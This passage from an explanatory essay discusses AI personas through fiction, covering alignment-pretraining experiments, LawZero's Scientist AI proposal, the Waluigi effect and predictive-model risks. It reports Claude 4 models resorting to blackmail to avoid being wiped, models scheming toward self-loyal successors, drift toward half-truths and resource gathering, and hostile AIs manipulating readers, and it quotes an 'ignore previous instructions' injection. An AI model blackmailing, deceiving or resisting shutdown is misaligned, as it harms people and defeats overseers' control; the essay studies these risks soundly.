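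Some evidence counts against a strong form of the shoggoth view. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the text as part of a computer file. A network with its own settled goals might have pursued them even without that formatting, but this one only predicted text.

Another test found something more like an author's influence. The researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide the Assistant's next task. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then continued the message from just before the result. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the model generally favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, whereas the network before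 post-training usually gave each side about 50%.

The Assistant doesn't flip the coin or report the result. The coin's result suits a purpose that nobody in the scene can act on, like the storm that keeps the traveller at the inn. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. The Assistant's traits may also have spread to the other characters, including the user. Marks and colleagues don't think the test settles which explanation is right.

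The RLHF Book describes a 2023 online discussion in which someone asked whether there was any real identity behind a model's characters, or only a pile of masks. One reply was that masks don't compute, so something underneath must do the acting. This shows that the network does the computation behind the characters, but not that it has goals, since a printing press also produces text without having any.

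Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect the goals to be mainly the Assistant's. A network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can use that ability to behave like a helpful person, and training tends to reuse existing abilities. They compare this with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a system for successful actions, can also teach a system to pursue a goal skillfully from scratch. Programs have learned superhuman chess this way without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues therefore think that much longer post-training could weaken their theory, although they saw no sign of this in 2025.

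*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how heavier training might distort an assistant's character. In the scenario, a pretrained network can simulate any author, and the first round of post-training fixes the author as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. Long training on difficult tasks then changes what honesty means to allow convenient half-truths, and gathering resources, at first a means to an end, becomes a goal in itself. The training alters the existing character rather than selecting another, until it no longer resembles anything in the pretraining text. If this is right, novels and psychology would be poor guides to such a system's goals.

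*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a persona growing into a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would develop differently from a human, and so would not arrive at the values a human would. If so, a well-behaved Assistant today would be little reassurance about its successors.

### Does the Assistant believe anything?

Even if only the Assistant has goals, philosophers can still ask what it means for it to have them. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three answers. Realists hold that the model actually has the persona's beliefs and desires, simulationists that the model simulates the persona, and fictionalists that the persona is a fictional character the model generates.

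The paper defends fictionalism. It argues that realists cannot explain how training would produce such mental states, and that simulationism raises difficult conceptual questions if taken literally. A simulation of a storm represents a storm that could exist without the simulation, but it is unclear what the model simulates when it plays an Assistant who exists nowhere else. Fictionalism avoids that problem because an author can write about someone who doesn't exist, as Doyle did with Holmes.

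Fictionalists advise researchers to distinguish a model's properties from those of its characters. The probe results on role-play partly support this advice, since they suggest that a model can represent what is true separately from what its character, Darwin, would say.

A realist might reply that beliefs and desires are whatever best explains behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind, which implies that the Assistant's goals could be real simply because they predict what the system will do. This reply is stronger for the Assistant than for Holmes, because the Assistant's goals may explain why a file has disappeared from someone's computer, while Holmes's explain only what Doyle wrote. But the writer's goals explained the innkeeper's lie, too, so a realist would need to rule out the routers, actors and authors in the table before attributing the Assistant's desires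 to the network.

The choice between realism and fictionalism about an AI assistant's goals makes little difference to someone who has lost a file, because calling a goal fictional doesn't settle what it can cause.

### Stories about good and bad AI

If a model bases the Assistant partly on AI characters in its training text, the Assistant might behave worse after the model trains on stories about murderous computers and better after it trains on stories about decent ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI. They then told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The second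 action is *misaligned*, meaning it goes against what the developers want.

The researchers based one set of questions on articles and a second set on textbooks. They generated documents about AIs in the situations from the first set, but not for the second. The figures are the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
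| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on situations that the added documents didn't describe. The evidence about bad examples is much weaker. Choosing at random would score 50%, so the added text on misaligned AIs only moved the model from slightly below chance to about chance, and it had no effect on the second set.

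Post-training reduced some of these differences. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AIs ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Such text made the final assistant worse only when the researchers added it late in training, though Marks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that it has this effect.

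The study also doesn't show that fiction has these effects, because the added documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots. Tice and colleagues separately tried using only stories, which worked far less well. Some were classics rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories spent many words on plot and scenery, and their situations were less like the test questions. The models may also have been too small to apply lessons from a story about a river journey to a situation as different as designing a successor AI.

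The study has other limits. The researchers could do only one training run for each condition, and they tested models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting. Training on text about well-behaved AIs also did not protect models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained them on a narrow set of bad examples.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test where an AI with access to a company's emails learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This would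 make sense if post-training had improved the character called Claude more than AI characters in general.

Researchers trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. In the best case, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories account for only part of this drop. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

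None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, so the model could learn why a good character acts as it does. This may be one reason they worked better than the rewritten classics, although Anthropic's models were also much more capable. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, and any stories about kind AIs might have worked equally well.

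The stories were plainly fictional, but they changed how the model behaved outside them. The same weakness led models to treat the claim that Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres as true despite labels, but here developers made good use of it.

After the training, the model gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks about a question and when they asked "what do you think". The difference remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn what a character called Claude believes without always answering as Claude.

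## How the Scientist AI proposal would read a novel

When someone asks an AI assistant a question, a language model writes the reply as a character's next line. *Scientist AI* is a plan for a system without such a character. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's central part, a predictor that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true.

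The predictor would still have to learn from stories. According to Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk, the plan is to use the same data as today's leading models, including ordinary human writing. That presumably includes a great many novels. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a system to reveal what it knows.)

### Probabilities instead of replies

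A query has two parts, a context x and a statement y. The predictor, Q, returns a single number, Q(y | x), which is its estimate of

P(y | x, D),

the posterior probability of y given the context and D, the full set of training records. A valid statement is one that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." "Hello!" is not valid, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is.

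Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on its prior, the theories it can consider and its data, and not on the effects of those answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data. A novelist chooses sentences for their effect on readers. To keep the predictor from choosing its answers this way, training must never reward it for their consequences.

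*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview of the plan by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act. The predictor should be highly intelligent, with no goals of its own and very limited means to act. If a task requires goals, they belong in an ordinary program around the predictor, where people can inspect them. That program also uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

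A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the data, and the predictor estimates how probable each one is. The Explainer does not have to be trustworthy, because a misleading suggestion does little damage if the predictor estimates its probability without bias. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. For a novel, the most useful suggestions would be about what a character wants and what the author wants.

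### Facts and communication acts

Before training, a process called *contextualization* (which Bengio earlier called "truthification") turns every source into two kinds of records. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records that someone said something, whether or not it is true, along with the source, venue and date. Even a claim in a scientific paper normally becomes a communication act.

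In the paper's example, "The Earth orbits the Sun" is a factual observation. The Flat Earth Society's FAQ claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s², as a substitute for gravity. The corresponding record is that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even if the claim itself is false. The predictor should give the claim a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

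Fornasiere and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with pages that say the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, while a predictor trained on attributed records would mainly learn more about the people who make it. The predictor's response is right if the pages copy one another, since a thousand copies of one page are hardly better evidence than the original. But if a thousand observers reported the same thing independently, a good predictor should give the claim more weight.

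Contextualization treats commands the same way. If a villain in a thriller shouts "ignore previous instructions", it records that a novelist wrote a scene in which he shouts this. The predictor has no more reason to obey him than a reader does. Bengio and colleagues expect this to partly protect against attackers who hide commands in web pages.

### Why the truth of a claim gets its own variable

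With attribution alone, the predictor might learn only what people tend to say. It could estimate how likely a physicist or a member of the Flat Earth Society is to call the Earth flat, without estimating whether it is flat. Therefore, whenever a communication act asserts a claim x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the latent variables that might explain it. It can add others, such as whether the author was lying or wanted to sell something. In Bengio's words, this forces the model "to commit" on whether the claim was true as well as whether somebody made it.

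Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the records better than habits of speech do. People's beliefs usually result from how the world is, and their statements result from their beliefs. One fact can also explain statements by many people in many languages. Facts constrain one another, whereas two people can contradict each other and the records of what they said will both still be true.

The saving is the same kind that made a goal a good explanation of the innkeeper's actions. With L for length, as before, a fact x is worth including when

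L(x) + Σ L(recordᵢ given x) < Σ L(recordᵢ).

Suppose 100 sources give the melting point of a compound, each naming one of 128 possible temperatures. Picking out one temperature takes 7 bits, so describing the sources separately takes 700. Stating the melting point once takes 7 bits. If each source then needs another half a bit, to allow for occasional errors, the total is 7 + 50 = 57. (The figures are invented.)

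However, "everybody repeats the same wrong figure" would be about as short an explanation. To tell a fact from a popular mistake, the predictor needs other kinds of evidence, such as a measurement or a complaint from a factory where the compound would not melt. Bengio and colleagues present the advantage of facts as an assumption that needs testing. Fiction would be a hard test, because thousands of texts place Sherlock Holmes in Baker Street, and "Holmes lived in Baker Street" explains them very briefly.

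A slightly longer explanation is that Arthur Conan Doyle published popular stories in which Holmes lived there. This also explains why critics call Holmes a character and why no landlord's accounts mention him. Doyle's publishing the stories is a fact about the world, so the preference for facts doesn't count against this explanation. A preference for short explanations should therefore lead to the right answer, provided that the Explainer suggests it and the data includes the critics' writing as well as the stories.

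### Watson's wound as a record

Bengio and colleagues do not discuss fiction. The record below extends their rules to it, and LawZero might choose a different record. The example comes from *A Study in Scarlet*, the 1887 novel that introduced Holmes and Watson. Near the beginning, Watson recalls being shot in the shoulder at the battle of Maiwand, in Afghanistan.

A simple program might produce the record "Dr John Watson said that a bullet hit him in the shoulder." This record is false because Watson never existed and so never said anything. The program could find support for it in the book, since the heading of the first part describes the text as a reprint from Watson's reminiscences, but that heading is also part of the fiction.

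A false record does more damage than a false sentence in a newspaper. The predictor estimates probabilities given all its records, so for any record r in D,

P(r | D) = 1.

If r names Watson as an actual speaker, the correct posterior for his existence is 1, and an encyclopedia entry can't lower it. Contextualization is supposed to prevent this by letting only true records into the data.

"Conan Doyle claimed that a bullet hit Dr Watson" names a real person, but Doyle was only pretending to make a claim, as Lewis put it, and his readers knew that. The predictor uses the names in its records to estimate how reliable each source is, and records like this would attribute thousands of false claims to Doyle. That would be a reason for the predictor to assign a lower probability to what he wrote in his history of the Boer War, which he did mean as fact.

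The paper's definition allows a better record. A communication act may be marked as a claim about the world, but it doesn't have to be, so a sentence in a novel can be left unmarked.

The record also needs to show where a chain of sources passes from the actual world into a fictional one. Quotations open the sections of LawZero's overview, and Fornasiere and colleagues credit one to Democritus, as quoted by Dionysius of Alexandria, as quoted by Eusebius. All three men existed, and any of them could have made a mistake. Another quotation comes from the Orange Catholic Bible, in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. Herbert existed, but that Bible exists only in his storyworld. The two credits look much alike, and a program has to record that only the second one passes into fiction.

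A record that works for Watson's wound could have these parts:

| Part | Entry | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of record | Communication act, not marked as a claim about the world | Actual world |
| Author | Arthur Conan Doyle | Actual world |
| Act | Published *A Study in Scarlet*, a novel, in *Beeton's Christmas Annual*, 1887 | Actual world |
| Narrator | Dr John Watson, who presents the events as his own memories | Storyworld |
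| Character | Watson as a younger man, an army surgeon | Storyworld |
| Content | A bullet hits the surgeon in the shoulder at Maiwand | The narrator's account |

The explanation can be written as a single sentence: "In 1887 Arthur Conan Doyle published a novel, *A Study in Scarlet*, whose narrator, Dr Watson, recalls that a bullet hit him in the shoulder at Maiwand." This sentence is true of the actual world, and Doyle is the only person it requires the predictor to believe existed.

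The narrator and the character have separate rows even though they are the same man, because a narrator can mislead readers about his younger self, as Dr Sheppard does throughout *Ackroyd*. The last row is therefore the narrator's account, which may differ from what happened in the story. Whether the bullet actually hit Watson is another latent variable, which the predictor has to infer from the whole book. A story within the story would need more rows.

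### What the predictor should answer

Once the record separates the levels, a question can refer to a specific level. The answers below are what a good predictor should give, not the output of any existing system.

| Statement | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| In *A Study in Scarlet*, a bullet hit Watson in the shoulder | Close to 1 | The narrator recalls it and nothing in that book contradicts him |
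| In *The Sign of the Four*, Watson has an old wound in his leg | Close to 1 | The later novel puts it there |
| A Dr John Watson who shared rooms with a detective called Sherlock Holmes took a bullet at Maiwand | Close to 0 | Doyle invented both men |
| British troops fought at Maiwand in 1880 | Close to 1 | Military records, with little help from the novel |
| Doyle wounded Watson to bring him home from the war, short of money and looking for rooms to share | High | The plot needs Watson to meet Holmes |
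| Doyle moved the wound to the leg by mistake | High, but less than 1 | The change has no obvious use in the plot |
| Doyle wanted readers to believe that Watson was a real man | Low | He published the book as a novel |

The first and fifth rows correspond to the two explanations of the innkeeper's lie. Watson came home because he was ill and wounded, and Doyle wrote him that way because Holmes needed somebody to share the rent and tell the story.

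The record should hardly affect the probability that the content is true of the actual world. By Bayes's rule, the odds of x after seeing the record are the odds before it multiplied by

P(record | x) / P(record | not x).

Doyle would probably have written the same sentence whether or not some real surgeon had been shot in the shoulder, so this ratio is close to 1. If a surgeon wrote the sentence in an application for an army pension, the ratio might be 0.6 / 0.02 = 30. (These figures are also invented.) The Explainer can therefore consider "x is true" for every sentence, including those in novels. Doing so does little harm, and it helps if somebody has mislabelled a memoir as a novel.

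Questions that don't specify a level are harder to handle. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to treat ambiguity in a question as a source of uncertainty, rather than be overconfident in one reading. Suppose someone asks whether a bullet hit Watson. The predictor gives a 0.7 probability that the person means the story, where the probability of a yes is 0.99, and 0.3 that they mean the actual world, where it is 0.01. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. That number reflects uncertainty about what the question means, but the person could easily mistake it for uncertainty about whether the bullet hit Watson. It would be better to ask whether they mean the story or the actual world.

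The paper lists intentions among the things that the data will never reveal, so it proposes asking about their probability instead. The statement "The evidence gives a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 that Doyle moved the wound by mistake" is either correct or incorrect given a prior and a fixed set of records, even though nobody can check what Doyle was thinking. More computing power can therefore bring the predictor closer to the right answer.

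Bengio and colleagues also define a test for overconfidence. With their tolerance ρ set at 0.1, a predictor fails on a statement if it gives a probability above 0.95 when the evidence supports less than 0.90, or below 0.05 when the evidence supports more than 0.10. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, assuming the predictor's answers converge on the correct posterior. The proof covers the questions people are likely to ask, so an odd question about an obscure novel could still get an overconfident answer.

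Some questions about stories may have no correct answer. Whether the snake in "The Speckled Band" climbed the bell-rope depends on which facts a reader brings to the story. Moral claims raise a similar problem for the paper, which limits its guarantees to claims with a definite truth value, although the predictor can always record who said what. A user asking about the snake could specify a rule for deciding what is true in the story, such as Lewis's Analysis 1.

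A system with this design could still write fiction. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor would keep the information needed to recover a language model's next-word predictions. For each possible word, a program would query the predictor for the probability that the text continues with a passage beginning with that word. The program could then use these probabilities to write a new Holmes story one word at a time.

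Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only factual questions, and none about how agents would behave. Otherwise, someone could learn to make a drug by asking what an expert chemist would do. Taken literally, the ban on questions about agents would also rule out asking what Holmes would do next, and perhaps why Doyle wounded Watson.

### Fairies, Napoleon and a missing cover

Doyle himself fell for a hoax. In 1917, two cousins in the Yorkshire village of Cottingley took photographs that seemed to show them with fairies. Doyle published them in *The Strand Magazine* in 1920 and vouched for them. In the 1980s, the cousins admitted that they had used paper cut-outs.

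Unlike the sentence about Watson, Doyle's article needs the mark for a claim about the world, because he believed it and wanted readers to believe it. The venue doesn't help to tell the two apart, since the *Strand* also published Holmes stories. The photographs are harder to classify. A camera makes a kind of measurement, so a poorly designed program might record "Fairies stood beside the girl" as a factual observation. But the camera recorded only the light that reached it from some winged shapes. The cousins claimed that the shapes were fairies, and the Explainer should also consider the possibility that they were paper.

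A *roman à clef* is a novel about real people under invented names. *Primary Colors*, published anonymously in 1996, follows Jack Stanton, a Southern governor running for president. Readers recognised Stanton as Bill Clinton, and the journalist Joe Klein later admitted to writing the book. In the record, the author would at first be "unknown", Stanton would belong to the storyworld, and "Stanton is based on Clinton" would be a latent variable with a high probability.

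A scene about Stanton is then weak evidence about Clinton. Suppose a certain kind of event has a 10% prior probability of having happened in Clinton's campaign. Klein would include a scene like it with probability 0.3 if it had happened, and 0.2 if it had not, since he might invent it for the plot. The posterior is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.21 ≈ 0.14.

The scene raises the probability from 10% to about 14%. A record that simply replaced "Stanton" with "Clinton" would turn Klein's inventions into accusations.

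An excerpt may also reach the program without a title or an author. If the page about Maiwand came from an unlabelled file, it could pass for part of a real surgeon's memoir. The record should then give only the words, where somebody found them and the date, and leave open whether the text is fiction. Suppose the Explainer proposes ten explanations, and the page comes from a novel in eight of them and from a memoir in the other two. A memoir would make the wound 90% probable. Ignoring the tiny chance that a novelist described a real wound by accident, the average probability of the wound is (8 × 0 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.18.

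If the program had guessed that the page was from a memoir and recorded that guess, the answer would have been 0.9, and the predictor could not have corrected the error. A program should therefore record that a text is a novel only when it has good evidence, such as a publisher's catalogue. Otherwise the predictor should infer whether the text is a novel, as it infers the author's purposes.

The predictor has to treat different sentences of a historical novel differently, and sometimes different parts of one sentence. In *War and Peace*, Napoleon stops beside the wounded Prince Andrei on the battlefield of Austerlitz. The battle took place and Napoleon won it, but Tolstoy invented Andrei, so the meeting never happened. The predictor needs a separate variable for each of these claims. Tolstoy also interrupts the story with essays arguing that great men do not direct history. He meant these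 as claims about the actual world, so marking the entire book as fiction would lose them.

### Can anyone build it?

The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues accept that the process may make rare errors, and propose to handle them by checking the data and having the system abstain when it is unsure. That is reasonable for occasional errors, but a program that mistakes narrators for actual speakers would do so in every first-person novel, and the resulting false records might seem to support one another.

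Another objection is that very little text outside science and mathematics would count as factual observation, so the predictor might not learn to use factual statements elsewhere. The reply is that "x is true" appears as a latent variable throughout the training data, and that language lets a system apply what it learns about some statements to new ones. Novels have the further advantage that a program can search their text, for example for the word "shoulder" in *A Study in Scarlet*, and its output counts as a factual observation. Claims about what the book contains therefore have a solid basis, even if claims about its author's purposes do not.

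When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meanings of latent variables would drift. "X is true" might come to mean, for example, "people who know the subject would say X." He suggested checking the meanings against those an ordinary language model would give. For fiction, that check could fail, because people usually drop the words "in the story". Most would agree that Holmes lived in Baker Street, and a language model trained on their writing might give the same answer. The paper's argument against drift is that a wrong meaning would fit badly with all the related evidence. There is plenty of such evidence about melting points, but much less about who lived in a house that Doyle invented.

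The system might also fail to reveal what it has worked out. Halfway through *Ackroyd*, it could have enough internal information to identify Sheppard as the murderer and still answer that it doesn't know. Bengio concedes that "unknown" might conceal knowledge, but claims that people could trust the system's confident answers, given enough data and computing power. The Explainer has to put its reasons into words, which should bring out some of that knowledge, but the paper acknowledges that a network could hold beliefs it never verbalises.

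Perhaps the most serious worry is that training could make the predictor ignore the labels. In the *Negation Neglect* experiments, models came to treat false claims as true despite warnings before and after each document. Denials worked much better when they were in the same sentence as the claim, which is where the proposed records put the attribution. A language model could predict the documents in those experiments equally well whether or not it treated the claims as true, but Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the correct posterior can satisfy completely, so a predictor that treated the claims as true would score worse.

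This answers the worry in theory, but the proposal does not show that training a large network can meet the requirement. Training stops before it reaches a perfect score, and a preference for simple beliefs could still affect the result. The proposal would also start from an untrained network instead of an existing language model, so results from one may not apply to the other.

The paper supports its case with proofs and informal arguments, and calls for tests of its main assumptions. One test would compare the predictor's answers for closely matched statements, such as "x" and "somebody wrote x". Another would check that translating a statement does not change its probability. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales, but they report no results. They expect to learn something before the predictor is complete, and Bengio and colleagues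 suggest that adapting an existing language model could provide early evidence.

Researchers could use such a model to test the record for a novel directly. They could write a new account of a surgeon's war wound, then train one copy of the model on records that present the account as a novel and another on records that present it as a memoir. Both copies should answer that the surgeon has a wound in the account, but only the copy trained on the memoir records should become much more confident that he existed.

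## Moriarty on the holodeck: are very capable fictional agents dangerous?

In a 1988 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an android called Data plays Sherlock Holmes on the holodeck, a room where a starship's computer creates people and places that visitors can touch. Data has memorised the Holmes stories, so he solves each mystery at once. His friend Geordi La Forge asks the computer for an opponent capable of defeating Data, when he should have said Holmes. The computer creates Professor Moriarty, Holmes's great enemy, and makes him intelligent enough to defeat Data. Moriarty works out that he is a character in a program, takes a crew member hostage and gains some control of the ship. He gives up control after the captain, Jean-Luc Picard, promises to store his program until someone finds a way for him to leave the holodeck.

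The episode's writer, Brian Alan Lane, only had to write that Moriarty was brilliant. Inside the story, the computer is also an author, and it had to make Moriarty good enough to beat an opponent who would fight back. A language model can be in either position. The episode combines four claims about characters like Moriarty, and any of them could be true without the others:

- To portray a brilliant planner, a system has to do the planning.
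- What the character says reaches people outside the story.
- The character can work out his own situation and act on it.
- The conventions of storytelling push characters towards betrayal.

### Writing a genius and being one

Doyle could write Moriarty as a criminal genius without having to plan a genius's crimes. In "The Final Problem" (1893), Holmes tells Watson that Moriarty organises half the evil in London, but readers see almost nothing of the organisation. Moriarty threatens Holmes, has men attack him in the street and follows him to Switzerland.

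Authors can also work backwards from a solution. Christie could decide how Sheppard killed Ackroyd and then choose what Poirot would notice. A writer who wants a character to find the factors of 8,633 at a glance can multiply 89 by 97 beforehand, but if a reader picks the number, the writer has to factor it.

La Forge's request rules out both shortcuts. The computer can't fix the ending in advance because Data chooses his own moves, and it can't defeat him just by announcing that Moriarty wins. Something in the ship has to find moves that work. The claim about planning is therefore false for most novels, but true when a text must contain a plan that works under conditions the author did not choose, unless the author can copy one.

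Language models use the same shortcuts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). The model wrote that no single solution existed. When the heading presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model announced a full solution and listed what the report would discuss. The passage described a solution, as Doyle described Moriarty's crimes, but did not contain one.

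A human author can't write out a working plan unless she can devise or find one, although she may spend months on what her character does in a minute. A model has the same kind of limit, but that limit may be much higher than the abilities of its usual characters. A model that could plan better than any person might still write ordinary plans when continuing text by ordinary people, because those are the most likely continuation. Asking for a more capable character could then bring out abilities that the model already had but nobody had seen.

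### Who hears Moriarty

In a 1993 sequel, Moriarty seems to walk out of the holodeck, but he has only created a copy of the ship inside it. Picard thinks the copy is the real ship and speaks his command codes aloud. The codes also work on the real ship, and Moriarty uses them to take it over.

A correct recipe for a poison is as useful when a character recites it in a thriller as it is in a chemistry book. Persuasion depends more on the audience. An innkeeper's lie about the trains can fool a traveller in the story without fooling the reader, who learned the truth on an earlier page. But a speech could persuade the reader too if it would persuade anybody, or if a model wrote it with its actual user in mind.

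An assistant with access to email can act without persuading a reader, so characters in many AI systems can affect the outside world. Even a clever plan does harm only when a person or program acts on it, so developers can reduce the danger either by preventing harmful plans or by limiting what can act on them.

### A character who learns what he is

If Doyle had given Moriarty a speech about being a character in a magazine, Moriarty would have gained nothing from it, since Doyle would also have written everything that followed. On the holodeck, Moriarty's discovery matters because it is true, it can help him get something he wants, and the computer that creates him also runs the ship.

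A language model's characters can resemble either Moriarty. A model has learned many facts about language models, servers and the companies that own them, so if its instructions describe the character as an AI assistant with access to certain files, the character's picture of his situation may be largely correct. Import makes this easier, because a model can add real computer networks to the world of a character whose instructions never mention them, just as a reader adds the real railway stations to Holmes's London.

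Hubinger and colleagues consider a company that bases its business decisions on a simulated interview with a successful executive such as Bill Gates. If the questions were odd enough, the simulated Gates might conclude that someone was using his answers to run a company. Some real people already believe they live in a simulation, and an accurate model should portray them that way, so the belief is not a problem in itself. The problem arises if simulated people get evidence that real people lack and start trying to influence the world outside the simulation. A model might avoid this by portraying people who don't notice the oddities, but the portrayal would be less accurate.

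The television episode treats Moriarty as conscious, which makes his plea to Picard moving, but a character can be dangerous without being conscious. If a model writes a character who notices an open connection and uses it, the connection is used whether or not anyone experiences anything. The character also needs a motive for doing harm, since most people who discover a fact about their situation do not take hostages. One theory is that models get such motives from stories.

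### The Waluigi effect

In 2023, the writer Cleo Nardo coined the term *Waluigi effect* for the idea that training a model to play a good character makes it easier to get the opposite character out of it. Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of Luigi, Mario's brother in the Nintendo games. Nardo gave several reasons. Texts that state a rule often go on to describe someone breaking it. Once a hero has been described, describing his opposite takes little extra information, because each trait only has to be reversed. Stories also often include characters who only pretend to be friends.

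Nardo added that the change tends to go one way. A traitor can behave like a friend for many chapters. But once a character has betrayed someone, later kindness does little to show that he was good all along, because a true friend never behaves like a traitor.

A calculation shows where this argument is weak. Suppose a model starts with a 5% probability that its friendly character is a hidden traitor, and that a traitor would reveal himself in any one reply with probability 0.1. After 20 friendly replies, the probability that he is a traitor is

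(0.05 × 0.9²⁰) / (0.05 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.95) ≈ 0.006.

Friendly behaviour is evidence of a friendly character, so the probability that the character is a traitor falls from 5% to under 1%. If the model writes according to these probabilities, the chance that a traitor ever appears is no more than the original 5%. Conversations would turn bad more often than that only if something else went wrong, such as a user writing a cruel line for the character or the model making a mistake that looks like malice.

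The calculation is too reassuring when a traitor is well written, because such a character waits for an opportunity worth taking. A reader learns little about him from twenty polite replies about cooking. To learn more, the reader would have to see him pass up a real chance to do harm.

Later experiments support part of Nardo's idea. Emergent misalignment shows that a helpful character can turn malicious after a little bad training. Claude 4 models may have resorted to blackmail in a test because it fit a dramatic story.

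Other results count against a strong pull towards betrayal. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, text about well-behaved AIs improved models' choices far more than text about misaligned AIs worsened them, and Anthropic's stories about decent AIs reduced blackmail. Later training on bad examples can still undo a good character, but that is a weaker claim than Nardo's, that making a character good makes his opposite easier to reach.

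### Text that a powerful AI might have written

A model can also portray a dangerous agent when nobody has asked for a character. Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in its training data. Given the start of a document, the predictor infers what sort of world and author could have produced it and continues accordingly. The inferred author may be an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it was evidence of a computer. GPT-3.5 ended one article on the future of AI by stating that an AI writer had written it.

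Suppose somebody asks such a predictor for a document, dated next year, that fully solves the alignment problem. With invented figures, the predictor gives people a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing one by then. It also gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence exists and would publish a convincing fake. The probability that the author is the hostile AI is then about

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.91.

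If the request were for a modest paper that people had a 20% chance of writing, the same calculation would give 0.001 / 0.201, or about 0.5%. The more extraordinary the request, the more likely the predictor is to continue the text as a hostile AI would. This can happen even if the training data include no writing by such an AI, because the predictor only has to assign some probability that one exists. The predictor need not be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust.

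One remedy is to describe a world where powerful AI is less likely. The prompt might imply that a disaster had destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or even that a nuclear war had set civilisation back but left enough researchers alive to continue their work. But a superintelligence that already existed could fake the evidence of the disaster, so it is unsafe to ask about a scenario that is less probable than such an AI.

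Splitting the work into many modest requests lowers the risk of each request, but not necessarily the total risk. If each request has an independent 0.5% chance of producing text by a hostile AI, about one in 200 will do so. Hubinger and colleagues also recommend asking for less. Once the predictor's answers have stopped improving, a more ambitious request adds danger without any benefit.

To be safe, they assume that reading what a hostile superintelligence would write is always fatal. That seems too strong for a predictor of ordinary ability, which can only give its best guess at how a superintelligence would manipulate the reader. Readers can also check some kinds of work themselves. Their plan to have models predict only human authors has also become harder to follow, since companies now train models to write as AI assistants.

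The hostile AI in this example is in Doyle's position rather than that of a fictional character like Moriarty, because the predictor treats it as the probable author of a document in the actual world, or in a world that might have been actual.

### Strategists inside short programs

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a stranger way for agents to get into a predictor. He considered an ideal method of prediction that uses the *Solomonoff prior*, also called the universal prior. In this method, every possible computer program is a candidate explanation of the data. A program L bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each additional bit halves the weight. The method discards programs whose output conflicts with the data and predicts with the rest.

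*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument with further examples. It goes roughly as follows:

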